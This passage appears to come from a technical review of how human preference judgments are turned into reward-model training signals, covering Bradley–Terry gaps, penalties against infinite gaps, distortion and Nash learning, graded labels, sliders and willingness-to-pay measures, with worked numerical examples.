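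Both formulas depend on the numbers of answers and judgments in the same way, so which method is better depends only on *σ_c*, *σ_o* and *B*. Comparisons are certainly better if *(5/κ²)σ_o²* is less than *σ_c²*, and scores are certainly better if *0.0008κσ_o²* is greater than *σ_c²*. These conditions are too far apart to decide most real cases. When *B* equals *σ_o*, the multiplier for comparisons could be anything from 0.00002 to 10,000. In the researchers' simulations with these values, it was at most about 9. They leave the exact dividing line to future work.

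For many answers of nearly equal quality, a standard calculation gives comparisons a squared error of about *0.79dσ_o²/n*, so they are more accurate than scores if *σ_o* is less than 1.13 times *σ_c*. If people compared two answers by scoring both and subtracting, *σ_o* would be 1.41 times *σ_c*, and scores would be more accurate. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only if a direct choice is less noisy than subtracting two scores, as it was in most of the crowdsourcing experiments. If a comparison takes twice as long as a score, because the annotator has to read two answers, *σ_o* must be less than 0.80 times *σ_c* for comparisons to be more accurate in the same amount of time.

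The advantage shrinks as the answers move apart:

| Gap, as a multiple of *σ_o* | Better answer wins | Information about the gap, compared with an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 21% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% |

In this model, a score is equally informative for an excellent poem and a terrible one, but comparing the two adds almost no information about the size of the gap between them. Spreading comparisons evenly over all pairs therefore wastes many of them when quality varies widely. A developer can avoid some of this waste by concentrating comparisons on pairs closer in quality.

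The model also makes scores look better than they are, because it leaves out rater offsets, unequal steps and the limit at 7. But it does the same for comparisons by assuming that *σ_o* is known. Win rates alone give gaps only as multiples of *σ_o*, so converting them into score units requires outside information.

### When each pair has only one judgment

The discussion so far has assumed that many people compare the same pair, which is realistic for ranking whole models. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena in which 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. But in the data for a reward model, each answer typically appears in just one comparison, so *N* answers have only *N/2* comparisons between them. Estimating a separate score for every answer would take at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons.

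A single win says very little. It gives an infinite estimate, and the 95% lower bound for the gap is −2.9, so the losing answer could easily be the better one. A reward model gets around this by calculating scores from features that answers share. In the simplest version, with features *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, the score is

*score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …*

and the gap between two answers is

*gap = β₁(x₁ − x₁′) + β₂(x₂ − x₂′) + …*

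The model has to learn only the weights *β*, and every comparison in which two answers differ on a feature helps estimate that feature's weight. Suppose annotators compare 100 different pairs of poems, each once, and the only difference that matters in each pair is a grammatical error in one poem. If the correct poem wins 75 times, the model estimates that an error lowers a poem's score by 1.10. This estimate is based on as much evidence as if 100 people had compared a single pair, and the model can apply it to a poem that nobody has judged. Real reward models use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and the features are hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

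This works only if the features reflect the differences that matter. Suppose grammatical errors matter a lot in half the pairs, where the correct poem wins 95% of the time, and not at all in the other half, where it wins 50%. The true gaps are 2.94 and 0, which average 1.47. If the features don't distinguish the two halves, the model fits the overall win rate of 72.5% and estimates a gap of 0.97 for every pair, which is wrong for both halves and lower than the true average.

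The standard formula also assumes, as Sun and colleagues point out, that the noise in people's choices has the same distribution for every instruction and every pair of answers. If people choose more consistently on one kind of instruction, the reward model will assign larger gaps there, because smaller noise affects choices in the same way as a larger gap.

Under these assumptions, and if the true score changes smoothly with the features, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted win rates approach the true ones as the data grow. The error bound shrinks roughly like *n^(−s/(s+d))*, where *s* measures smoothness and *d* is now the number of features. With *s* = 4, quadrupling the data halves the bound if there are four features, but lowers it by only about 0.1% if there are 4,000. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough data, but not why it works with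 realistic amounts. Presumably, far fewer than 4,000 features matter in practice.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model doesn't need to get the gaps right, because its purpose is to identify good answers and any score that ranks answers correctly will do that. This holds for picking the best of several answers, but not for training with a penalty, as Fay's and Gus's sonnets showed.

If no set of scores fits the data, the procedure still produces one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry win rates closest to the real ones, on a measure that gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The estimated gaps therefore depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose poem A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators can always tell which poem is better, but half the time they pick at random. The better poem then wins 75% of the time in every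 pair, including A against C. From the win rates for A over B and B over C, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 90% of the time.

| Pairs in the data | Fitted gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| A–B and B–C, equally often | 1.10 |
| all three pairs, equally often | 0.76 |
| all three, with ten times as many A–C | 0.58 |

The annotators behave identically in all three rows, but the estimated gap is almost twice as large in the first row as in the last.

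### When one answer always wins

An infinite gap causes problems in training as well as in reporting a number. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worked out its effect on training in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The table uses the earlier formula for a penalty of strength *γ* to show how often a model that started out giving two answers equally often would give the worse one after training.

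| Win rate of the better answer | Fitted gap | Worse answer after training, *γ* = 1 | Worse answer after training, *γ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 20% | 47% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1% | 39% |
| 100% | infinite | 0% | 0% |

A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point in the first two rows. It has no effect in the last row, where the fitted gap requires the largest change, even though the developer included the penalty to prevent large changes.

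This can happen even when people disagree, because a small sample can make them look unanimous. If the better answer would win 80% of the time in the long run, it has a 51% chance of winning all of three comparisons. With one comparison per pair, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also object to the log-odds scale, on which raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Training that maximises log-odds may therefore put a lot of weight on answers that already win almost every time.

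Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think a separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it doesn't fit the data perfectly and so never gives infinite scores. Developers often restrain it further on purpose. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, although stopping the training early can help. The researchers propose a variant, IPO, that replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty keeps working. In the two-answer example, an answer that always loses would still appear 38% of the time with *γ* = 1. Their experiments use only very small artificial problems, so they illustrate the argument but give little evidence of how much it matters for large models.

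Other methods keep the log-odds but penalise extreme gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term that restrains the gap as the predicted win rate approaches 100%, and proves that the best fit is then finite. But a penalty can't supply information that the comparisons lack. For 20 wins out of 20, a simple correction that adds half a win and half a loss gives a gap of 3.7, while adding a whole win and a whole loss gives 3.0. Both are consistent with the data, from which we can infer only that the gap is probably above 1.8.

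### Confusability and importance

Even with unlimited data, all these methods measure how rarely people confuse two answers. Developers usually want to know how much better one answer is, which can be quite different. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, the corrected answer might win 99% of the time in both cases, and both gaps would then be 4.60.

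Repeated comparisons can also rank the gaps in the wrong order. Suppose the answer without the spelling mistake wins 99% of the time, but the medical error is a subtle mistake in a dose, and the correct answer wins only 80% of the time because some annotators overlook the error. The Bradley–Terry gaps are then 4.60 and 1.39, which makes the spelling mistake look more than three times as bad, even though no annotator thought the dose mattered less.

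Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained only on which answer won. This suggests that people can report something that the choice of a winner leaves out. However, the first model had the advantage of being trained on the kind of data it had to predict, and a difference in units alone could explain part of the second model's error. Their other argument is weaker. They found that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model makes an assumption about how judgments of the same pair vary, not about how gaps vary from one pair to another.

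Defenders of the model can reply that it may still put the gaps in the right order. Suppose the win rate for each pair depends on the gap divided by the noise for that pair:

*p = F(gap / noise)*

where *F* is any function that increases with the gap. If the noise is the same for two pairs, the one with the higher win rate has the larger gap. This holds for Thurstone's model, for Bradley–Terry and for any other *F*, so the order of the gaps is much safer than their exact sizes. If the noise differs, the order is still right as long as the larger gap exceeds the smaller one by a greater factor than its noise does.

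Thurstone (1927) had already identified this condition in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, where he criticised handwriting scales that treated two differences as equal if judges noticed them equally often. He imagined three specimens, A, B and C, each with one and a half times the ambiguity, or dispersion, of the one before. B is better than A by an amount equal to A's dispersion, and C is better than B by an amount equal to B's. B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71% of the time, but the second gap is one and a half times as large. He thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights, which all look alike, but "hardly likely" for English compositions.

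The reply is therefore most convincing for pairs that differ in the same way. If annotators compare versions of one poem with one, three or six grammatical errors, the noise is probably similar each time, and the win rates should put the gaps in the right order. The reply is much less convincing when one pair differs in spelling and another in medical accuracy, because most people can check spelling but few can check a dose. The win rates also have to stay measurably below 100%. If a medical error is 500 times as bad as a spelling mistake and the noise is the same, the model orders the two gaps correctly in principle, but when the better answer in each pair never loses, no realistic number of comparisons would show which gap is larger.

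A developer can test for unequal noise by checking whether two answers that tie with each other do equally well against a third. They would if all answers had the same noise. When they don't, at least one of the fitted gaps is wrong. In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C are equally good, but C is much more ambiguous. When judges compare them directly, each wins half the time, but B wins perhaps 90 or 95% of the time against a weaker specimen, A, while C wins only 70 or 80%. The example involves several hundred judges, so an ambiguous specimen may be one that each judge is unsure about, or one that some judges consistently like and others consistently dislike.

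## What is lost when many people's choices are pooled

Suppose a model can explain an error message in two ways. Answer A is terse, and answer B spells out every step. Of the people who ask, 60% are programmers who slightly prefer A, by 1 point. The other 40% are beginners who can't follow A and prefer B by 10 points. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But B is better on average, by

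*0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points*

The programmers and the beginners in this example find the same text useful to different degrees, and neither group is making a mistake. Economists call this usefulness the text's utility to each group. Casper and colleagues object that training methods usually treat such differences between annotators as noise, so "the majority wins". In three earlier projects they cite, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

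### Comparing strengths between people

The figure of 3.4 assumes that a point is worth the same to a programmer as to a beginner, which we can't establish from their choices. If we multiply all the programmers' utilities by 10, they still make the same choices, even between lotteries, but A is ahead by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. The ranking flips once a programmer's point is worth more than about 6.7 of a beginner's.

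The economist Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that averaging people's utilities requires comparable differences in utility, such as how much more B helps a beginner than A helps a programmer. The philosopher John Rawls's rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person requires comparable levels of utility instead. Harsanyi notes that we all make such comparisons, but that many economists and philosophers think we know too little about other people's minds for the comparisons to mean anything. Lionel Robbins argued this in 1932, and Kenneth Arrow built his theory of voting on the same view.

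If Robbins is right, recording only winners loses nothing here, because there was no true average to find. That is hard to accept when a beginner who can't fix the computer seems to lose more than a programmer who has to skim two extra paragraphs, even if nobody can say exactly how much more.

### High median or high average

The same problem can arise with a single annotator if the value of an answer depends on something the record omits. In Casper and colleagues' example, option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks its value and judges it to be worth 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average even if the overlooked cases count as 0. Casper and colleagues conclude that training on comparisons favours a high median (1 for A, 0 for B) over a high average.

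This is exactly right when one option has a fixed value, as A does here. When both vary, the option with the higher median can lose. If one answer is worth 0, 5 or 6 with equal chances and another is worth 1, 4 or 9, the first has the higher median, but the second wins five of the nine possible pairings. With error-free choices, the median of one option's lead over the other decides the winner. In Casper and colleagues' example, A's lead over B is 1 in most cases and −9 in the rest, so the median lead is 1 and the average is −3. For the error message, the median lead is also 1, and the average is −3.4.

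### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of this loss. They had elections among software agents in mind, which often have an exact utility for every candidate but vote by ranking them. The distortion of a method is

*best achievable average utility / average utility achieved*

in the worst case over all utilities that the voters might have. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible.

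Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give an example with two options. Half the voters prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, so the vote is tied and a voting rule may pick *a*. But *a*'s supporters may be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for each option, while *b*'s supporters have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The average utility is then about ¼ for *a* and ¾ for *b*, so picking *a* gives a distortion (the ratio of the two averages) of about 3.

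This ratio depends on where zero is, unlike the size of a gap. Suppose the programmers' utilities are 10 for A and 9 for B, and the beginners' are 0 and 10. A averages 6 and B averages 9.4, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.57. If we add 10 to every utility, nobody's preferences change, but the ratio falls to 1.21. Researchers deal with this by convention, for instance by requiring every person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. A distortion therefore measures the loss only on the scale the researchers chose.

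### Why errors help

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied the idea to training language models. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal *β* times the gap in utility. People choose at random when *β* is 0, and they choose the answer they prefer more reliably as *β* grows. At *β* = 5, someone picks the better answer 99.3% of the time when the gap is 1, the largest possible, and 62% of the time when the gap is 0.1.

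Dividing the utilities in the error-message example by 10 puts them on this scale, so the programmers' gap is 0.1 and the beginners' gap is 1.

| *β* | Programmers who choose A | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |
| no errors | 100% | 60% |

The beginners almost never choose A in any row. The programmers' preference for A is so weak that they often choose B by accident, and B wins overall unless *β* is above about 16. Random choice makes weak preferences count for less, which is desirable when the goal is to maximise the average.

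Classical voting theory assumes error-free rankings, which treat a slight preference and a strong one alike. With such rankings, the worst-case loss for rules without randomness grows with the square of the number of candidates, *m*, if each voter's utilities add up to 1. Choosing the candidate with the most first places achieves this rate. At least 1 in *m* voters rank the winner first, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/*m* for their favourite, so the winner averages at least 1/*m*², while no candidate can average more than 1. The worst-case loss has no finite limit under the Borda rule, which gives candidates a point for every rival they beat on each ballot.

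The ranking of voting rules by distortion changes when choices are random. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, prove that Borda's distortion then has an upper limit that depends on *β* but not on the number of candidates. Counting first places does worse, because its distortion can still grow with the number of candidates or exponentially with *β*, whichever is smaller.

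All of this depends on people making more errors when they care less. If everyone clicks at random 10% of the time, A still wins 59% of the comparisons, and the errors don't show how much anyone cares. The model also compares strengths between people by giving everyone the same *β*. A hasty beginner who makes as many errors as an almost indifferent programmer would therefore count as almost indifferent too.

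### The loss that remains

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))*

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data. For large *β* this is roughly *β*/2.

| *β* | Better answer wins at the largest gap | Unavoidable distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
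| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

At *β* = 5, the average utility may therefore be as low as 39% of the best achievable. If people choose the worse answer 1% of the time when the gap between two answers is largest, *β* is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The bound gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because their choices then contain less information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

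The proof uses a population like the following one, with numbers chosen here for *β* = 5.

| | The special answer | Every other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for 20% of people | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 80% of people | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The minority's gap is ten times as large as the majority's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50% (to 99.3%, compared with 62%). The majority has four times as many people, so the two groups' choices cancel out and every answer, including the special one, wins half its comparisons. A method that uses only these results can't identify the special answer. If there are 100 answers, it will almost certainly choose a different one, with an average utility of 0.08 instead of 0.20, a factor of 2.5. Making the majority's utilities smaller, and shrinking the minority so that the groups still cancel out, raises the factor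 to 2.53.

A second comparison from each person could help. If everyone compared the special answer with two others, and each person's errors were independent, about 31% would choose it both times, compared with 25% for an ordinary answer against two other ordinary ones. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under some conditions on how utilities vary. But common methods pool the comparisons without using who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their bound still applies to any method that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every other by majority. Both of the training methods they compare do this.

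### Reward models and Nash learning

Standard training fits one reward model to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single person. Halpern and colleagues explain that when people disagree, the reward model, given unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, which is the Borda rule. It does so because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share.

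Gölz and colleagues favour an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game. Two models each write an answer, and the model whose answer a randomly chosen person prefers wins the point. The goal is a model that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. If answer A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the solution is to give each answer some of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

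One of the possible rivals is the model with the best achievable average utility, and this leads directly to a guarantee. At *β* = 5, Gölz and colleagues' inequality for average utilities becomes

*Nash model's win rate − ½ ≤ 1.25 × (Nash model's average) − 0.493 × (best average)*

No rival beats the Nash model more than half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The best average is therefore at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times the Nash model's average, and this factor equals the unavoidable loss.

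For standard training, Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case is about *β* or more when *β* is large, and at most the square of the unavoidable loss, or 6.42 at *β* = 5. Alipour and Goyal lower this limit to twice the unavoidable loss, or 5.07. These figures leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a limit on how far the model may move, standard training can do much worse, as in this version of Gölz and colleagues' example with *β* = 5:

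| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Win rate against *c* | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

In a direct comparison, *a* beats *b* 71% of the time. But if *c* appears in the data 200 times as often as *a* or *b*, the reward model mostly fits the comparisons with *c* and scores *b* above *a*. This does no harm if the trained model can answer *c*. If the starting model almost never writes *c* and the trained model has to stay close to it, training moves the model from *a* to *b* and loses a factor of about 6.5. In the worst case, this factor grows exponentially with *β*. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of 2.53 because it compares the models that training could produce.

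The weakness may be easier to avoid than it first appeared. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. They prove that standard training is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the two match and the developer also caps extreme rewards. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers.

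Nash learning doesn't account for how strongly people prefer an answer either. If A and B are the only answers and programmers reliably pick A, it gives everyone A, as standard training does. Its advantage is that it loses no more information than the limits of the data make unavoidable.

### Losses in actual ratings

These bounds describe the worst population that the model allows. They don't show that real users resemble a population of 80% nearly indifferent people and a minority with strong preferences who happen to cancel them out. If everyone has the same favourite answer, choosing it loses nothing, whatever *β* is.

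Measuring the loss in actual data requires knowing how strongly people feel. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They generated one comparison from each person in the training data, trained on the winners, and checked the results against the ratings of people they had held out. In the main test, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so the theoretical bound was infinite. Nash learning nevertheless had an average distortion of only 1.28 for whichever of six overlapping groups did worst, such as groups defined by age or coffee expertise. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue, and the figure was 1.36.

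These losses are small partly because Brodkey and colleagues limited how far any method, including the ideal one, could move from serving all options equally often. Serving coffees at random had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning's. The ratings may also have the uneven steps and personal offsets described earlier. The experiments didn't include standard reward-model training or people's judgments of text, but they do show that a method's loss can be modest even when its bound is infinite.

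Brodkey and colleagues' method uses what the developer knows about each person to serve different groups differently. It reduced the worst-group distortion to 1.08 for coffee and 1.07 for the answers about the sky. In the error-message example, a model with information about who was asking could give A to programmers and B to beginners. Doing so would score 0.6 points higher on average than giving everyone B, and nobody would have to decide how many of a programmer's points equal one of a beginner's.

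## Ways of recording how much better one answer is

A developer who wants to know the size of a gap can ask the annotator to report it along with the winner. The annotator's offset still cancels, as it does in a choice, but the stretch now affects the size of the reported gap. Cara reports that poem A leads poem B by 2 points and poem C by 4, while Dan, whose stretch is half of hers, reports leads of 1 and 2. Both report a second gap twice as large as the first, so the developer can compare the two gaps using either annotator's reports. But if Cara judges only A and B while Dan judges only A and C, each reports a lead of 2 points, and the developer wrongly concludes that the gaps are equal.

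Combining reports therefore requires a unit that means the same to Cara as to Dan. The unit must also mean the same for a poem as for medical advice if the reports are to be used to compare improvements across instructions, which can't be done when only the winners are recorded.

### "Slightly better" and "significantly better"

In a graded comparison, the annotator picks the better answer and says how much better it is, usually by choosing a label. This probably takes little extra time, since the annotator has already read both answers. The public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use a seven-label scale, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better".

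The developer then has to turn the labels into numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways of doing so. All of them start from the usual training loss for a recorded winner, which is −log σ(gap), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This loss shrinks as the winner's lead in the reward model grows. For Llama 2, a language model from 2023, the developers experimented with a margin *m* that depends on the label:

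*loss = −log σ(gap − m)*

With a margin of 3, the preferred answer must score 3 points higher than the other to get the loss that a tie would get without a margin. HelpSteer2 instead multiplied the loss by a weight, so that a pair labeled "significantly better" counts as much as three pairs with the weakest label. The third method treats each label as a win rate.

| Label | Margin | Weight | Assumed win rate | Gap implied by the win rate |
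|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | | 65% | 0.62 |

In each case, the developer sets the unit by choosing the numbers. The margins make the steps between labels equal, while the win rates make the top step two and a half times as large as the bottom one, and the annotators' labels don't show which spacing is right. The margins and weights also set no upper limit on the gap, so the best fit for a pair judged only once is still an infinite gap, even if the label was "slightly better".

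### Learning where the labels begin and end

Afsharrad and colleagues propose estimating the numbers from the data, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. They assume that cut-points divide the line of possible gaps into intervals, one for each label. An annotator perceives the gap with some noise and reports the label of the interval where it falls. The probability of a label is then

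*P(label) = σ(upper cut-point − gap) − σ(lower cut-point − gap)*

The highest label has an upper cut-point of infinity, so its first term is 1. The lowest label has a lower cut-point of minus infinity, so its second term is 0.

Suppose the cut-points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 when poem A is ahead, and −0.5, −1.5 and −3 when poem B is. If the true gap is 2, the chance that the annotator calls A "better", the label between 1.5 and 3, is

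*σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35*

The same calculation gives the other probabilities:

| Label | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is significantly better | 27% | 73% |
| A is better | 35% | 19% |
| A is slightly better | 20% | 5% |
| About equal | 11% | 2% |
| B is better to any degree | 8% | 1% |

Training adjusts the reward model's scores and the cut-points together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The labels partly solve the problem of unanimous choices. If A beats B every time and the label is always "better", the best estimate of the gap is 2.25, halfway between the cut-points. The estimate still goes to infinity only if the label is always the highest one. Labels can also distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from corrected medical advice when both corrections win every comparison, as long as annotators call the first "slightly better" and the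 second "significantly better".

But the method doesn't fully determine the unit of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large cut-points, and the strength of this penalty helps determine the size of the scores. This doesn't matter for ratios between gaps, which stay the same if all scores grow by the same factor. A larger problem is that the method uses the same cut-points for all annotators. If Dan says "significantly better" only for enormous improvements, his labels lead the model to estimate smaller gaps than Cara's do. Separate cut-points for each annotator could correct this, but would require many labels from each.

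Tests of the method covered 12 combinations of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two HelpSteer datasets and two benchmarks. The version with the same cut-points in both directions had the highest average score in 7 of them. Across all 12, it averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for assumed win rates. These benchmarks only test whether the reward model picks the better answer, so a gain of about 2 points doesn't show that the gaps are more accurate.

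A better test of the gaps is whether the reward model can predict the labels. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older methods, with cut-points fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the cut-points during training clearly helped, but coming within one level is a lenient standard on a seven-level scale, because always predicting "about equal" would meet it for every pair with one of the three middle labels.

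Compared with ordinary training on winners, the method reduced the number of wrong rankings on one benchmark from 433 to 282, and the worse answer's average lead in those errors from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the average lead is hard to interpret because the penalty on cut-points also keeps all the scores small. An error of 0.50 is less serious than one of 3.83 only if a point means the same in both models. Dividing each average by that model's typical gap would have made the comparison fairer.

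The researchers also shifted labels by one level to imitate annotators who use the labels differently. Even with every label shifted, the benchmark average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. They attribute this stability to the cut-points, which can compensate for a systematic shift. Picking winners may also depend little on the exact strengths.

### Using only the order of the leads

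A developer can avoid the stretch by using only the order of each annotator's leads. If Dan calls one lead "clear" and another "slight", the first is larger on his scale whatever his stretch is. Kaufmann and colleagues built their ResponseRank method on this idea. They sort comparisons by strength within a group, such as all those by one annotator, and add an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom. The reward model then tries to make this ranking as likely as possible. For one clear preference with gap *s* and one slight preference with gap *w*, the probability of the ranking is

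*P = [eˢ / (eˢ + eʷ + 1)] × [eʷ / (eʷ + 1)]*

This is 0.49 if the clear preference has a gap of 2 and the slight one a gap of 1, but 0.22 if the gaps are swapped. Training therefore favours a larger gap for the clear preference but does not specify how much larger. Under some assumptions, enough rankings of this kind can determine the relative sizes of all the gaps, just as enough overlapping comparisons of lengths can determine relative lengths.

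Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and labelled each preference "slight" or "clear". Four people judged each pair. Ranking by these labels improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers suggest that people's reports of strength are noisy, and that one label was much more common than the other, which left fewer pairs to rank. Ranking the pairs by how many of the four people agreed worked better, with a gain of 3.0 points. But measuring agreement means repeating the comparison on a small scale, since several people must judge every pair.

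### Sliders for the strength of a preference

A slider lets annotators record how much better one answer is in finer steps than labels allow. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, compared sliders with ratings in three pairs of experiments. The texts were Wikipedia introductions with different ways of referring to a person, weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and short descriptions of pictures of furniture or faces. In one experiment of each pair, people rated single texts. In the other, they saw two texts and moved the pointer on an unnumbered slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference.

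In the next table, the first number in each cell is for ratings and the second is for sliders. Kendall's *W* measures agreement among annotators. It is 1 when they all produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement.

| Texts and criterion | Judgments | Agreement | Significant differences between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 300 / 300 | 0.54 / 0.72 | 19 / 26 of 45 |
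| Wikipedia, fluency | 300 / 300 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 27 / 24 of 45 |
| Weather, clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 0.50 / 0.63 | 24 / 34 of 55 |
| Weather, readability | 484 / 1,210 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 23 / 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 7 / 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 15 / 22 of 28 |

Sliders improved agreement about clarity in all three cases but made little difference for fluency. Belz and Kow conclude that people can report the strength of a preference consistently. With sliders, they also found more significant differences between systems in five of the six rows. However, four of those five rows come from experiments that collected at least two and a half times as many slider judgments as ratings, which makes differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of judgments, sliders did better on clarity and worse on fluency.

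One can calculate from the published statistics how much of the variation in scores is associated with the system that wrote the text, which partly corrects for the amount of data. For the clarity of the picture descriptions, this share is about 5% with either method. For the clarity of the forecasts, it is 33% with ratings and 19% with sliders. But a slider value also depends on the rival text, which lowers the share even if people judge equally well. A rough calculation suggests that the share for the forecasts would have been about as low as with sliders if people had rated both texts and one rating had been subtracted from the other.

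Belz and Kow also argue that differences between annotators mattered less with sliders. For the picture descriptions, annotators' average ratings differed greatly, but their average slider positions hardly did. This shows that the offset had gone but not that the stretch had, because someone who moves the pointer twice as far in both directions still has an average near the middle. The Wikipedia experiment is a better test of stretch, because one text in each pair was always the human-written original. If people mostly prefer the original, those who move the pointer further will have a more extreme average. The averages for fluency did differ significantly between annotators there, which is what unequal stretches would produce.

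### What people would pay

Annotators can record how much better one answer is as an amount of money, which already has a unit. For the dataset in their 2025 paper, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. The annotators gave over 25,000 of these judgments and said informally that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than only picking a winner. One large amount, 6.34 after rescaling, was for getting a proper explanation of data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?". A small one, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

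If an annotator would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first is worth five times as much to that person, as long as each dollar is worth the same to them. But a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a rich annotator might pay ten times as much as a poor one for every improvement. This is another difference in stretch, and if the developer pooled the amounts, the rich annotator's judgments would dominate the training.

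Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This works if the annotators see similar pairs. But if one judges medical advice and gives amounts of $10, $50 and $90, while another judges poems and gives $1, $5 and $9, both sets become 0.31, 1.53 and 2.76. If the two annotators are equally rich, the correction removes a real tenfold difference in value. Whitfill and Slocum justify the step with a theorem that multiplying all the values by one constant doesn't change which model is better. But the theorem doesn't cover multiplying different annotators' values by different constants, which can change the relative weight of pairs that different people judged. Giving every annotator a random sample of all the pairs would make the correction much safer.

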